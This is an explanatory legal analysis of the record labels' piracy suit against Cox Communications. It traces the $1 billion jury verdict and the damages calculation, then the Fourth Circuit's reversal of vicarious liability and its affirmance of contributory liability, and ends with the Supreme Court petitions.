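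Cox had a point about the burden of proof, because a statistic about BitTorrent as a whole cannot show what any one subscriber did. But winning this argument would not have helped Cox much. Subscribers who had bought the songs would still have infringed by sharing them online, because buying a song does not include the right to distribute copies. O'Grady held that the evidence of distribution was enough on its own.

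### The hard drive

Cox later challenged another piece of the labels' evidence, a hard drive that they had presented as containing the songs subscribers pirated. TorrentFreak's *Cox Appeals Billion Dollar Piracy Verdict Over ‘Concealed Evidence’* reports that Cox found new information in the labels' suits against two other ISPs, Charter and Bright House, indicating that the files had been re-created later using hash values. Cox said the files dated from 2016, after the claim period had ended, and in January 2022 it asked O'Grady to set aside the judgment.

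He refused that March. Karpan (2022), in *Cox's Attack On $1B Music Piracy Verdict Falls Short*, quoted him as saying the discrepancies were of "no consequence". According to Complete Music Update, he reasoned that the dates on the drive were not relevant and that Cox could have pressed the matter harder at trial. The labels said Cox had known all along that the files carried 2016 dates. Cox appealed this ruling as well.

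O'Grady's view makes sense if the only issue is what the subscribers shared. A file downloaded in 2016 with the same hash as one from 2013 almost certainly has the same contents. The dates could matter more to the question of what Cox knew. If MarkMonitor had not checked the original files before it sent the notices, the notices were less reliable at the time than the jury might have thought. But the later date of the copies on the drive does not by itself show that MarkMonitor skipped the earlier check.

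### Cox's conduct and the verdict

The jury also heard how Cox had treated the subscribers named in the notices. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Zabek and his deputy, Sikes, and saw the emails about keeping paying customers. One email gave Cox's reason for reactivating accounts it had terminated: "in this challenging time, we want to hold on to every subscriber we can."

Cox defended itself by citing its warnings and suspensions and its figures for how well they worked. Throughout the trial it stressed how much people depend on the internet daily, which made termination a severe penalty. It also argued that its service was not essential to piracy, because customers could get internet access elsewhere and file sharing would continue without Cox.

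The labels answered the suggestion that they should have pursued the infringers themselves with testimony from Steven Marks, formerly the RIAA's top lawyer, about the difficulties of its earlier campaign against individuals. Cox and other ISPs had identified subscribers only when a court ordered them to.

On December 19, 2019, the jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of all 10,017 works. It also found the infringement willful and awarded the labels $1 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Hit With $1 Billion Loss in Sony-Warner Copyright Trial* (2019), the verdict was the fifth-largest in the United States that year. Cox said it would appeal.

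The pretrial ruling on knowledge probably made it easier for jurors to find willfulness. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Federal Jury Slams Cox Communications with $1 Billion Verdict for Copyright Infringement*, if Cox knew of the infringement, jurors could find it willful by deciding that Cox had recklessly disregarded the labels' copyrights or had been willfully blind. O'Grady had already settled the question of knowledge, and the emails gave the labels plenty of material to argue recklessness or willful blindness.

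The verdict did not specify how Cox had contributed to the infringement. O'Grady's instructions asked whether Cox had "induced, caused, or materially contributed to" it, so jurors could answer yes without choosing among the three. On appeal, the labels defended the finding only as material contribution. They never obtained a separate finding of inducement, which became a serious weakness in 2026 when the Supreme Court rejected material contribution as a basis for liability.

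### Why O'Grady upheld the verdict

Cox asked O'Grady to overrule the jury, and he declined on June 2, 2020. He could overturn a finding of liability only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, viewed in the light most favorable to the labels. He therefore ruled that the labels had enough evidence to support the verdict, but did not say that he would have reached it himself.

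On business customers, he added to his earlier reasoning by looking at Cox's contracts. The terms for business accounts prohibited infringement, covered service provided over Wi-Fi, and said that Cox would investigate complaints and could suspend or terminate service. Cox had thus anticipated that someone else might infringe through a business's connection, and had kept the power to respond.

The same power to suspend or terminate accounts satisfied the first half of the test for vicarious liability, the ability to supervise. The second half, a direct financial interest, was harder for the labels to prove because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. Cox cited a 1998 Senate report on the DMCA, which said that flat fees would not ordinarily count as a direct benefit from infringement. O'Grady pointed out that the report also said courts should take a "common-sense,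 fact-based approach" and made an exception for services whose value lies in access to infringing material.

O'Grady then turned to a Ninth Circuit case in which America Online (AOL) had escaped vicarious liability for lack of evidence that it had "attracted or retained" subscribers because of infringement. He took the word "retained" to mean that a company could benefit by keeping infringing customers, even if piracy had not attracted them. Emails showed that Cox weighed infringers' monthly bills when deciding whether to terminate their service. He held that this was enough for a jury to find *some* direct benefit, "no matter how small".

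Cox's emails are good evidence that it retained infringing customers for their money, but not that those customers stayed with Cox, or paid it more, because they could infringe. The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious liability verdict in 2024 for essentially this reason.

On contributory liability, Cox's knowledge was already settled, so O'Grady had only to decide whether a jury could find that Cox had materially contributed. He compared two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2007, both in suits by Perfect 10, which complained that websites were infringing its images. In one, the court held that credit card companies had not materially contributed by processing the sites' payments, because the infringement could happen without any payment. In the other, it held that Google could be held responsible for helping users find infringing images if it knew about them and failed to take simple steps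 to prevent further harm. O'Grady wrote that Google had been liable, which overstates the decision. As his own 2019 opinion noted, there were unresolved disputes about the notices Google had received and how it had responded.

He thought Cox was closer to Google than to the card companies, because its service was "indispensable to each instance of P2P infringement on its network". That is true of any ISP, so it does not distinguish a company that helps infringers from one that merely sells them the same connection as everyone else. On this theory, Cox's contribution was wrongful because Cox kept providing the connection after it knew that particular subscribers were using it to infringe.

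Cox argued that it had taken simple measures by warning and suspending subscribers. O'Grady agreed that the record contained ample evidence of these efforts, but said it was for the jury to decide how genuine they were and which witnesses to believe. He acknowledged "valid arguments on both sides of this issue" and deferred to the verdict.

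## How did the damages reach $1 billion?

A copyright owner who wins a case can recover its actual losses and the infringer's profits or, at any time before final judgment, choose statutory damages instead. Statutory damages are an amount per infringed work, within a range set by Congress, and the owner does not have to prove any loss to get them. The labels chose statutory damages. The minimum is $750 per work and the maximum is normally $30,000, but the jury's finding of willful infringement raised the maximum to $150,000. Congress had increased that higher limit from $100,000 in 1999.

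The total depends on the number of works, so Cox owed one award per song, whether one subscriber had shared it or a thousand. This rule usually limits what defendants owe, but it helped Cox less because the labels' case covered about 57,000 accounts, and among that many people someone was likely to have shared almost any popular song.

### The instructions to the jury

Judge O'Grady told the jurors to award an amount they found "fair under the circumstances". His instructions, reprinted in Cox Communications and Sony Music Entertainment's *Joint Appendix* (2025), listed eight factors they could consider:

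- the profits Cox earned because of the infringement
- the expenses Cox saved because of it
- the revenue the labels lost because of it
- the difficulty of proving the labels' actual damages
- the circumstances of the infringement
- whether Cox acted willfully or intentionally
- deterrence of future infringement
- the need to punish Cox, if its infringement was willful

In deciding what would deter infringement, the jurors could also consider Cox's total profits and how an award would affect its position in the market. O'Grady told them that the labels did not need to prove actual damage, and that the award did not have to reflect any damage they did prove. The jurors received no weights for the factors and no formula for converting them into dollars.

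### From $7.5 million to $1.5 billion

With 10,017 works, the jury had a very wide range to choose from:

| | Per work | Total for 10,017 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $750 | $7,512,750 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $300,510,000 |
| The jury's award | $99,830.29 | $1,000,000,014.93 |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $1,502,550,000 |

Almost $700 million of the award was possible only because the jury found willfulness. Cox argued on appeal that O'Grady had practically decided that question himself by telling the jurors that the knowledge he had already found Cox to have was enough to make its own infringement willful.

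The jury very likely chose the $1 billion total first, so the award of $99,830.29 per work is little guide to what the jurors thought any particular song was worth. Under the verdict form, they were supposed to decide an amount per work and then multiply it by the number of works, 10,017. But $99,830.29 is $1 billion divided by 10,017, to the nearest cent, and it is hard to see how jurors would have reached that figure by considering what the infringement of one song deserved. They also wrote a total of exactly $1,000,000,000, although the product is $14.93 higher. Haynes Boone suggested that the jury had aimed for a large, round number to punish Cox.

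The award was two-thirds of the maximum, but lawyers described its size differently. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Cox Communications Penalized With $1 Billion Jury Verdict in Copyright Infringement Lawsuit* (2019), called it close to the top of the range, while O'Grady stressed that it was more than $50,000 per work below the limit.

### What did the piracy cost the labels?

Cox's damages expert, the financial analyst Christian Tregillis, estimated the labels' losses for the jury. He started with the roughly 113,000 infringement notices that covered works in the case. Many of the files were whole albums, so each notice covered about six tracks on average, for a total of 677,000.

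Tregillis then assumed that each of these tracks replaced a purchase from a store such as iTunes, where a download cost $0.79 to $1.29. The labels' share was up to $0.90 for the recording and $0.10 for the composition, so he counted $1 per track. That comes to about $677,000, and the jury awarded nearly 1,500 times as much.

The estimate was in some ways generous to the labels, because Tregillis assumed that everyone who pirated a song would otherwise have bought it, and he counted the full dollar even when the labels owned only the recording or only the composition. But he left out the copies that subscribers passed on to other people. On cross-examination he agreed that the iTunes price buys a song for personal use, not permission to distribute it to countless strangers, and that the labels had never sold anyone such permission. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the harm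 from the files MarkMonitor saw, but not of all the harm.

The labels did not offer a competing total. Lehr, their economist, testified that the data needed to calculate one did not exist, because no one can tell how many further copies are made from a file once it is online. The labels relied on the damage to the whole industry. Their lawyer told the jury that annual music revenue had fallen by half between 2004 and 2014 because of peer-to-peer piracy. Even if piracy caused all of that decline, Cox's subscribers were only some of the people responsible, and the claims covered less than two years of that period.

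Cox's gains were also small compared with the award. Its lawyers, citing expert testimony, put its profits from the infringement between $376,262 and a fraction of $21.3 million. Even the full $21.3 million would be about 2% of the award.

### Why O'Grady refused to reduce the award

Cox asked O'Grady to reduce the award or order a new trial under Rule 59 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 59 gave him more freedom than he had in reviewing the verdict on liability, because it allowed him to weigh the evidence and judge witnesses' credibility. He still refused, in the June 2020 opinion reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

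O'Grady was reluctant to interfere because Congress had set the range and the Supreme Court had held in 1998 that copyright owners have a right to a jury's decision on the amount. He also thought the evidence supported a large award. Cox said the jury should have looked only at profits from the infringing subscribers' internet service. O'Grady allowed the jury to consider Cox's wider business because Cox sold internet access together with television and telephone service, and its employees had worried that a customer who lost one would cancel the others. He also allowed the jury to consider harm to the whole music industry, as a court had done in a case against an individual file sharer.

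Cox's lawyers said the award was the largest award of statutory damages in any copyright case, and that it exceeded the total of all such awards from 2009 to 2016 by more than $400 million. The largest previous award to survive an appeal was $136 million. O'Grady found these comparisons of little use because each jury hears different evidence.

That answer is weaker for BMG's case against Cox, where the jury awarded less than a fifth as much per work. At that rate, Cox would have owed the labels about $179 million. O'Grady pointed out that the labels represented much more of the music industry and that BMG's jury had not found Cox vicariously liable. The Fourth Circuit later reversed the finding of vicarious liability, which removed the second difference, and set aside the award because that finding might have influenced the amount.

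Cox also argued that the size of the award violated its constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court's test comes from a 1919 case about an Arkansas railroad that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents. The Court upheld a penalty about 113 times that sum. It held that a penalty fixed by law need not be proportionate to the victim's loss, and is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

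Cox relied on a more recent case in which a federal appeals court had ruled that $1.6 billion in damages for telemarketing calls were unconstitutional. O'Grady found that case different in important ways because the telemarketer had made its calls for about a week, had plausibly believed they were legal and had done little harm to the people it called. The law in that case fixed the damages for each call, while Cox's jury could choose from a wide range. He also reasoned that Cox could have foreseen its liability because it knew how many notices it was receiving and Congress had published the maximum damages per work.

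Cox warned that, at the rate MarkMonitor was finding infringement, the labels' reasoning could make Cox liable for $1 billion a day. O'Grady replied that this was impossible, because Cox had capped the number of notices it would accept. His reply is a fair criticism of Cox's conduct, but it does not explain what would limit the damages against an ISP that accepted every notice.

### Harm and deterrence

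The main criticism of the award is that it was out of proportion to the harm. It comes to about $17,500 for each of the roughly 57,000 accounts in the case, while the record industry had usually settled with individual file sharers for $3,000 to $11,000. Cox had not copied anything itself, and its lawyers argued that such a company should pay less than a direct infringer, but O'Grady found no legal basis for this.

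The labels replied that statutory damages are also meant to deter and punish, so a jury can award more than compensation. An infringer who only had to pay the price of a download if caught would have little reason to obey the law. They also argued that changing a rich company's behavior takes a larger penalty than changing a poor one's. Their lawyer told the jury that Cox paid its owners dividends of $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. O'Grady accepted this reasoning and held that jurors could consider a defendant's overall wealth. He added that they could have concluded that Cox's market position was secure from its own emphasis on how much people need the internet.

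Deterrence justifies an award well above Cox's gain, because copyright owners do not catch or sue every infringer, but it is harder to justify one this large. A company deciding whether to keep infringing customers would compare the likely penalty with what those customers bring in, whatever its total wealth. The award was 47 times the $21.3 million from which Cox's lawyers derived their highest estimate of its profits. That multiple would make sense as deterrence if Cox had only about a 2% chance of having to pay, but two groups of copyright owners had sued it over this period and both had won at trial. Much of the $1 billion therefore looks like punishment, which the jury instructions allowed.

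### Is an album one work or many?

Cox also tried to lower the total by reducing the number of works counted. Under section 504(c)(1) of the Copyright Act, "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work" for statutory damages. A compilation is a collection of existing material, such as an anthology of poems. Cox argued that an album is also a compilation, so the labels could collect only once for all the songs on it.

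The labels' 6,734 recordings appeared on only 1,453 copyright registrations, according to *Cox's Post-Trial Response Brief Regarding Derivative and Dropped Works* (2020), because record companies often register an album's songs together. The number of registrations does not determine the number of works and is only a rough guide to the number of albums. But if each registration had counted as one work, the recordings' share of the award would have fallen from $672 million to $145 million at the jury's rate. Even with all 3,283 compositions counted separately, the legal maximum for the total award would have been about $710 million, less than the $1 billion the jury awarded.

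Federal appeals courts disagree about how to treat such collections. Several ask whether each part has "independent economic value", as a television episode may have apart from its series. The Second Circuit rejects that test because Congress made no exception for valuable parts of a compilation. In 2010 it allowed one award per album where the owners had released only complete albums, even though the infringers sold the songs individually. In 2016 it allowed an award for each song the owners had also released as a single.

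O'Grady followed the 2016 decision. Executives from Sony and Warner had testified that people could buy the songs individually, and Tregillis had himself used the price of a single track. This approach makes sense for music sold online, but it largely eliminates the one-award rule for albums, since iTunes and similar stores sell most albums song by song.

In 2024, the Fourth Circuit did not decide whether an album counts as one work. It held that Cox would lose on this point either way, because Cox had not shown the jury which songs were on which albums, and the labels' lists of works did not name the albums. In a similar case against another ISP, Grande, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to rule that each of 1,403 songs qualified for its own award, and it set aside the damages.

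### Recordings and compositions

Cox did persuade O'Grady that a recording and the composition it contains should count as one work. The Copyright Act lists sound recordings as an example of a derivative work, a work based on an earlier one. The labels answered that the two should count as one work only when the same owner held both copyrights. Otherwise, as a New York court had reasoned, two owners could each collect an award if they sued separately but would have to share one if they sued together.

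O'Grady thought separate suits would be rare and procedural rules might prevent them. He was more concerned about how quickly awards could multiply. He gave the example of a three-minute "mash-up" built from ten recordings, each with its own composition. On the labels' reading, one willful infringement of that song could cost $3 million.

He therefore asked Cox in June 2020 to list the works that overlapped, and said he would multiply the corrected number by the jury's $99,830.29. Cox compared the labels' list of recordings with their list of compositions. Some titles, such as "Locked Out of Heaven", appeared once on each list and were easy to match. But "Angel" appeared four times among the recordings and three times among the compositions, so Cox had to check the registrations. It concluded that 2,370 recordings overlapped with compositions in the case.

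Cox also asked O'Grady to remove one duplicate and 67 works that the labels had dropped from their suit against Charter, another ISP. When the judge in that case ordered the labels to produce more documents proving ownership, they responded by withdrawing more than 400 works. All of Cox's changes together would have reduced the count to 7,579 works and the award to $756,613,767.91.

On January 12, 2021, O'Grady, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, refused to change the number of works. He admitted in his order that he had been wrong to think the recount would be "ministerial", meaning that it would require no judgment. Cox had weighed artists, albums, owners and publication dates to decide which works matched. Whether works matched was a question of fact for the jury, and Cox had not given the jury the evidence to answer it.

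Cox had known before the trial that the jury would have to decide this. It had planned to show the overlap on slides during Tregillis's testimony, but O'Grady excluded the slides because Tregillis's expert report did not include the analysis. Cox then proposed that the jurors compare the two lists themselves. O'Grady thought they could not reasonably be expected to do that for thousands of titles without a witness to guide them.

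Cox had some grounds for complaint. The labels' own expert had matched recordings to compositions by title to show that subscribers had infringed the compositions, but after the verdict the labels argued that too many songs shared titles to be sure which ones matched. Tregillis had also told the jury that the 10,017 copyrights covered only 7,608 tracks, which is very close to Cox's later count. The Fourth Circuit therefore slightly overstated the point when it wrote that the jury had heard no evidence of how many works overlapped. But Tregillis gave that figure while estimating lost sales. He did not identify the overlapping works for the jury, and O'Grady did not instruct the jurors to count them once.

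On appeal, Cox limited its claim to 2,235 recordings whose overlap it said was undisputed. Removing them would have cut the award by about $223 million at the jury's rate. Like O'Grady, the Fourth Circuit refused because it could consider only the evidence that the jury had seen. The labels had challenged his ruling that a recording and its composition are one work, but the court did not decide whether he was right.

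A correct count might not have reduced the award. If the jury wanted to award $1 billion, it could have reached that total with about $128,500 for each of the remaining 7,782 works, which is still below the maximum. O'Grady had anticipated this objection in June 2020 and rejected it, because the Copyright Act sets damages per work and the jury had already chosen the amount per work.

In a separate order on January 12, 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia directed its clerk to enter a $1,000,000,000 judgment for the labels, omitting the extra $14.93.

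## Why did the appeals court find that Cox did not profit from infringement?

Cox appealed the $1 billion judgment to the Fourth Circuit. Three judges heard argument in March 2022 and ruled on February 20, 2024, in a unanimous opinion by Judge Allison Jones Rushing. She began with vicarious liability and reversed the jury's verdict on it. As a result, the labels also lost their $1 billion award. Her opinion is in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

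To hold Cox vicariously liable, the labels had to prove that it profited directly from its subscribers' infringement and that it had the right and ability to supervise them. Rushing found that they had not proved direct profit. That was enough to defeat the claim, so she did not decide whether Cox could supervise its subscribers.

Judge O'Grady had held that Cox's power to suspend or terminate accounts satisfied the supervision requirement. Cox Communications' *Brief in Opposition* (2024) said that an ISP only transmits data, and that Cox could not monitor what its customers did online or block particular sites. Both descriptions can be true, so the answer depends on whether ending a customer's service counts as supervising how the customer uses it. The labels said Cox had given up most of this argument, because on appeal it had disputed its control only over business customers, about 5%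 of its subscribers.

### From the dance hall to AOL

Vicarious liability grew out of the rule that an employer is responsible for what employees do on the job. Courts gradually extended it to other relationships in which one party could control another's infringement and made money from it.

Rushing's main example for music was *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.*, a 1963 Second Circuit decision. A separate business ran the record counter in a department store and sold bootleg records there. The court held the store liable because it could supervise the counter and took a percentage of every sale, which earned it money each time someone bought a pirated record.

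The Second Circuit also compared a landlord with the owner of a dance hall. A landlord who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable if the tenant infringes copyrights on the property. The owner of a dance hall is liable when a hired band plays songs without permission, because the music brings in paying customers. In a 1929 case, the Seventh Circuit held a dance hall owner liable even though he had not chosen the songs and did not know they were copyrighted.

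In *Fonovisa, Inc. v. Cherry Auction, Inc.* (1996), the Ninth Circuit considered a swap meet where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission on these sales, but it collected money from shoppers for admission, parking and food. The court held that this revenue could be a direct financial benefit because the cheap pirated recordings were a "draw" for customers. After *Fonovisa*, a copyright owner could show direct profit without tracing money to an infringing sale if the infringement attracted customers who paid for something else.

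In 2001, the Ninth Circuit found that Napster had a direct financial interest in its users' infringement even though it did not charge them. The court reasoned that more pirated music attracted more users, and that Napster's future revenue depended on how many users it had.

America Online (AOL) won on this point in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004). Its subscribers could reach an online forum where people had posted copyrighted books, and AOL stored the files on its servers. Access to forums made AOL's service more attractive in general, but the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that customers had subscribed for the pirated books or canceled when AOL cut off access to them. The court also relied on the 1998 Senate report's view that flat fees are ordinarily not a direct benefit from infringement.

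Rushing concluded from these cases that the infringement must *cause* the financial benefit, for example by attracting customers or leading them to pay more. The labels offered three theories of how Cox had benefited.

### Keeping infringers for their monthly fees

The labels mainly argued that Cox profited by keeping infringers as customers, a theory O'Grady had accepted. Their main evidence was the emails in which Cox employees considered subscribers' monthly bills.

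Rushing accepted that Cox had kept infringing subscribers in order to collect their fees, but not that those fees were profit from infringement. Subscribers paid the same amount whatever they did online, and Cox would have collected just as much if all of them had stopped infringing. She wrote that an ISP always loses money when it cancels a subscription, but that this shows only that it profits from selling internet access.

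O'Grady looked at what Cox would lose if it disconnected the infringers, while Rushing looked at what it would lose if they stopped infringing but remained customers. Her comparison is the better test of whether infringement caused the profit, because disconnecting a household ends its lawful use of the internet along with its piracy. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025) similarly argued that a landlord who refuses to evict an infringing tenant may want to keep the rent, but does not profit from the infringement.

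Like O'Grady, the labels drew some support from *Ellison*, where the Ninth Circuit had looked for evidence that AOL kept subscriptions because of infringement or lost any by blocking it. They argued that they had supplied the evidence missing in that case, because they had shown that Cox expected to lose revenue if it acted against infringers.

But AOL had cut off the infringing material, and its customers could keep their subscriptions. If many had canceled, that would have been good evidence that they were paying for the pirated books. Cox expected to lose revenue because it would be canceling the subscriptions itself, and that loss is not evidence of why the customers had bought them. The labels would have had a stronger case if they had shown that customers left Cox after its warnings or suspensions because they could no longer share music.

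### Was piracy a draw?

The labels also argued that the ability to infringe attracted customers to Cox, and they asked the court to let the jury infer this from the volume of infringement. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network came from peer-to-peer file sharing, and the labels said more than 99% of peer-to-peer use was infringing.

Rushing held that the figures fell well short of showing that Cox profited from infringement, even if 13% was a lot. People need the internet for many reasons, and the labels had not identified any infringing subscriber who bought internet access to pirate music. There was also no evidence that anyone had chosen Cox over a competitor because it was lenient with infringers.

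Traffic share is also a poor measure of how many people were infringing or how much infringing mattered to them. A few heavy users can account for much of a network's traffic, and a movie takes up far more data than a song, so little of the 13% may have been music.

Cox Communications said its network carried only half the average amount of infringing traffic and that it did more than other ISPs to deter infringement. If so, it probably did not attract an unusual number of pirates. New customers would also have had trouble finding out how rarely Cox terminated anyone, since its published terms prohibited infringement. An existing customer who still had service after ten notices was in a better position to know and might well have stayed for that reason, but the labels had no evidence that anyone did.

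Two federal trial courts had already rejected the draw theory in suits against other ISPs, Grande in 2018 and Bright House in 2020. The judge in the Grande case pointed out that pirated music is available on the internet generally, so it does not give people a reason to choose one ISP over another.

### Did heavy infringers pay more?

The labels' third theory relied on Cox's prices. Cox charged a flat fee for each level of service, but the faster levels cost more. Residential subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices between 2012 and 2014 paid more per month, on average, than those with one or two. The labels argued that file sharing uses a lot of data and that Cox had advertised its speeds by how quickly customers could download songs, so a jury could find that some subscribers had paid extra to infringe.

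The labels' best evidence of a link between infringement and revenue showed the two rising together. But Rushing found that it could not support an inference about why people bought faster service. The labels' own expert had testified that legal streaming and video games also use a lot of data, and he did not claim to know why any customer had chosen a more expensive plan. A household with many internet users might also want a faster connection.

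Household size could explain the whole pattern. A family with three teenagers is more likely than a person living alone to need a fast connection and to draw 20 notices, even if nobody chose the plan for piracy. To rule this out, the labels could have compared households of similar size and internet use, or asked customers why they had upgraded.

Still, Rushing was strict about what a jury could infer. She had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the labels, and under *Ellison* the benefit did not have to be large. Among thousands of heavy file sharers, a few could plausibly have paid for more speed partly to download music faster. But the labels could not identify any such customer, and Rushing would not let a jury assume that one existed.

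Marks and Blankman (2024), in *Vacating a Billion-Dollar Damages Award, the Fourth Circuit Clarifies the Applicable Standards*, concluded that fees alone do not make a subscription business vicariously liable, even if it knows that a customer is infringing and declines to end a service that also has lawful uses.

### The labels' petition

In March 2024, the Fourth Circuit refused to rehear the case. On August 15, Cox asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling on contributory liability. The next day, the labels asked it to review the ruling on vicarious liability (No. 24-181).

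The labels argued that a company profits from infringement if it expects to profit from the broader operation in which the infringement occurs. Cox would meet that standard because it sold internet access for profit and subscribers used that access to infringe. The National Music Publishers' Association and other music groups supported the labels' petition, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici File Briefs Supporting Competing Petitions in $1 Billion Copyright Case* (2024). They called the Fourth Circuit's approach "cramped" and said the common law standard is based on a defendant's financial interest in the whole enterprise.

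The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle disagreements among the appeals courts, and the labels said the Fourth Circuit had departed from five others. All six courts require a direct financial benefit, but in Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024), the labels said the courts disagreed about what that requirement means in practice.

The labels based their strongest argument on *Fonovisa*. The swap meet's operator had told the Ninth Circuit that vendors paid the same rent whether or not they sold anything, much as Cox said its subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, but the operator still lost. The labels added that the Ninth Circuit had cited no evidence that shoppers came to the swap meet for pirated records.

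Neither point helps the labels as much as they suggested. The operator also earned money from shoppers, and the pirated records could attract more of them. The court cited no evidence because the case had not reached trial. It was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, and the complaint alleged that customers came for counterfeit recordings at "bargain basement prices". The labels suing Cox, by contrast, had a twelve-day trial in which to prove that piracy attracted customers.

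*Leonard v. Stemtech International Inc.* (2016) gave them better support. Distributors for a nutritional supplement company had used a photographer's pictures of stem cells on their websites without permission. The Third Circuit held the company vicariously liable because the pictures made its products look more credible and could have attracted buyers, without requiring proof that they had. This suggests that some courts are more willing than Rushing was to let juries infer that infringement drew customers. But the purpose of advertising is to attract customers, so the inference was easier to make about the pictures than about piracy on an internet connection.

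Cox Communications denied that the appeals courts disagreed. It said the defendants in the cases the labels cited had lost because infringement brought in customers, and that the Fourth Circuit would have decided those cases the same way. Cox also thought the labels had misapplied the dance hall comparison, because its subscribers were like the customers who pay to come in and dance, not performers hired to entertain them. The Department of Justice similarly said that even if a dance hall is liable for its band's infringement, it may not be liable when a customer records the show on a phone.

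The parties also disagreed over a 1917 Supreme Court case about a hotel that hired musicians to play in its restaurant. The hotel said the performance was not "for profit" because diners paid only for their meals. The Court rejected this argument because the hotel had hired the musicians to make money. The labels considered the case a foundation of the dance hall rule. Cox replied that the Court had been interpreting a phrase in a copyright law that Congress later repealed, and that the music was a draw for diners in any event.

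Cox's main practical objection was that the labels' rule would make ISPs liable for all their subscribers' infringement. Every ISP expects to profit from selling internet access. If the power to terminate accounts also counted as supervision, as O'Grady had held, every ISP would meet both parts of the test, even for infringement it knew nothing about. The labels answered that the safe harbor already protects ISPs that deal responsibly with repeat infringers, and that Cox had lost this protection through its own conduct. The safe harbor does limit the problem, but an ISP that fell outside it would still have almost no defense.

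The labels warned that the Fourth Circuit had given ISPs the benefit of the safe harbor without its conditions, so no ISP would take those conditions seriously. This was an exaggeration in 2024, because the same ruling left Cox liable for contributory infringement and facing a new trial on damages.

### Why the denial was not an endorsement

In November 2024 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on both petitions. In May 2025 the Department of Justice recommended granting Cox's petition and denying the labels'. It thought the Fourth Circuit had ruled correctly on vicarious liability and saw no disagreement among the appeals courts. The labels called the government's support for Cox "bewildering" and said only the vicarious liability ruling deserved review (Lidgett, 2025, *Sony Fights Feds' 'Bewildering' Support Of Cox's High Court Bid*).

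On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court followed the government's recommendation, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Will Review Cox Communications’ Petition on Infringement Liability for ISPs* (2025). The Court's docket, *Sony Music Entertainment, et al., Petitioners v. Cox Communications, Inc., et al* (2024), shows that it denied the labels' petition and lists no reasons.

A denial means that fewer than four of the nine justices voted to hear the case. It sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the decision below. They may have thought Rushing was right, seen no conflict to resolve, or thought the case a poor one for deciding the issue. Cox had argued that it was a poor one because the labels had not made their "broader operation" argument in the Fourth Circuit, which the labels denied, and because the Court might end up deciding the case on supervision instead.

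Rushing's ruling therefore binds federal trial courts in the Fourth Circuit's five states (Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas), but appeals courts elsewhere can disagree with it. The denial ended the labels' vicarious liability claim against Cox, leaving them only the finding of contributory liability to defend before the Supreme Court.

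## Why did the appeals court still hold Cox liable?

In the same opinion, Judge Rushing upheld the jury's finding that Cox was contributorily liable for its subscribers' infringement. Under the test from *Gershwin*, the labels had to prove that Cox knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Judge O'Grady had decided knowledge before the trial and the jury had decided material contribution, so Rushing reviewed the two separately. She took Cox's best argument about knowledge seriously but rejected it because Cox had raised it too late (*Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

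### Knowing what a subscriber will do next

The Fourth Circuit had set the standard for knowledge in BMG's case. An ISP was liable only if it was willfully blind or knew that infringement was "substantially certain" to result from continuing to serve particular subscribers. Willful blindness was not at issue in this appeal.

Rushing read this standard as requiring Cox to know that more infringement would follow, because Cox's alleged wrong was continuing to serve an account after receiving a notice that someone had used it to share a song. Past infringement is evidence of that knowledge, but it isn't conclusive.

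She said a jury could have considered Cox's data, which Cox said showed how well each step of its thirteen-strike system reduced later infringement. It could also have considered the labels' emails implying that Cox kept some habitual infringers even though its employees expected them to infringe again. From this and other evidence, a jury could have decided whether Cox knew that customers with three or more notices were substantially certain to infringe the labels' copyrights again, either by downloading another song or by distributing one they already had.

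Cox would have had a good chance of persuading a jury about many of these customers. It ignored the first notice about a customer and sent a warning after the second. By its own figures, slightly more than half of the customers it warned drew a third notice, but fewer than a quarter drew a fifth. So most customers who reached the labels' threshold of three notices never drew a fifth. Fewer people stopped infringing than these figures suggest, but the figures still make it hard to say that a third notice made further infringement substantially certain.

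Even the email about the customer who paid $317.63 a month said only that he would "likely fail again", which is weaker than "substantially certain". The labels could have proved substantial certainty much more easily for subscribers with ten or twenty notices against them.

### The argument Cox raised too late

On appeal, Cox said O'Grady should have left this prediction to the jury. Rushing refused to consider the argument because Cox had not made it in the trial court.

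When the labels asked O'Grady to rule on knowledge in 2019, Cox attacked only the quality of MarkMonitor's notices. It said they lacked information and were too vague to tell it which users had infringed which works, and that the labels needed more evidence that the infringements had happened. Cox did not argue that past infringement fails to prove knowledge of future infringement, nor did it mention the "substantially certain" standard in its brief opposing the labels on this point.

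A party that fails to raise an argument in the trial court normally forfeits it and cannot use it on appeal. Otherwise its opponent would lose the chance to answer with evidence. The labels, for example, might have shown how often subscribers with three notices went on to receive more. Cox pointed to pages of its brief where it said it had raised the issue, but Rushing found no such argument there. Appeals courts can make exceptions in unusual circumstances, such as a fundamental error, but Cox did not claim that any applied.

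Cox's omission is easier to understand because the BMG opinion described the standard in more than one way. Near the end, Judge Motz wrote that the jury at BMG's retrial should have to find that Cox "knew of specific instances of infringement" or was willfully blind to them. Read alone, that passage seems to require knowledge of past infringement. O'Grady quoted it and applied it in 2019. Rushing acknowledged that everyone in the trial court, including the judge, seemed to have assumed that such knowledge was enough. Still, Cox had strong reason to read the new standard closely, since it was the defendant in BMG's case and had won a new trial there because the jury instruction on knowledge was too loose.

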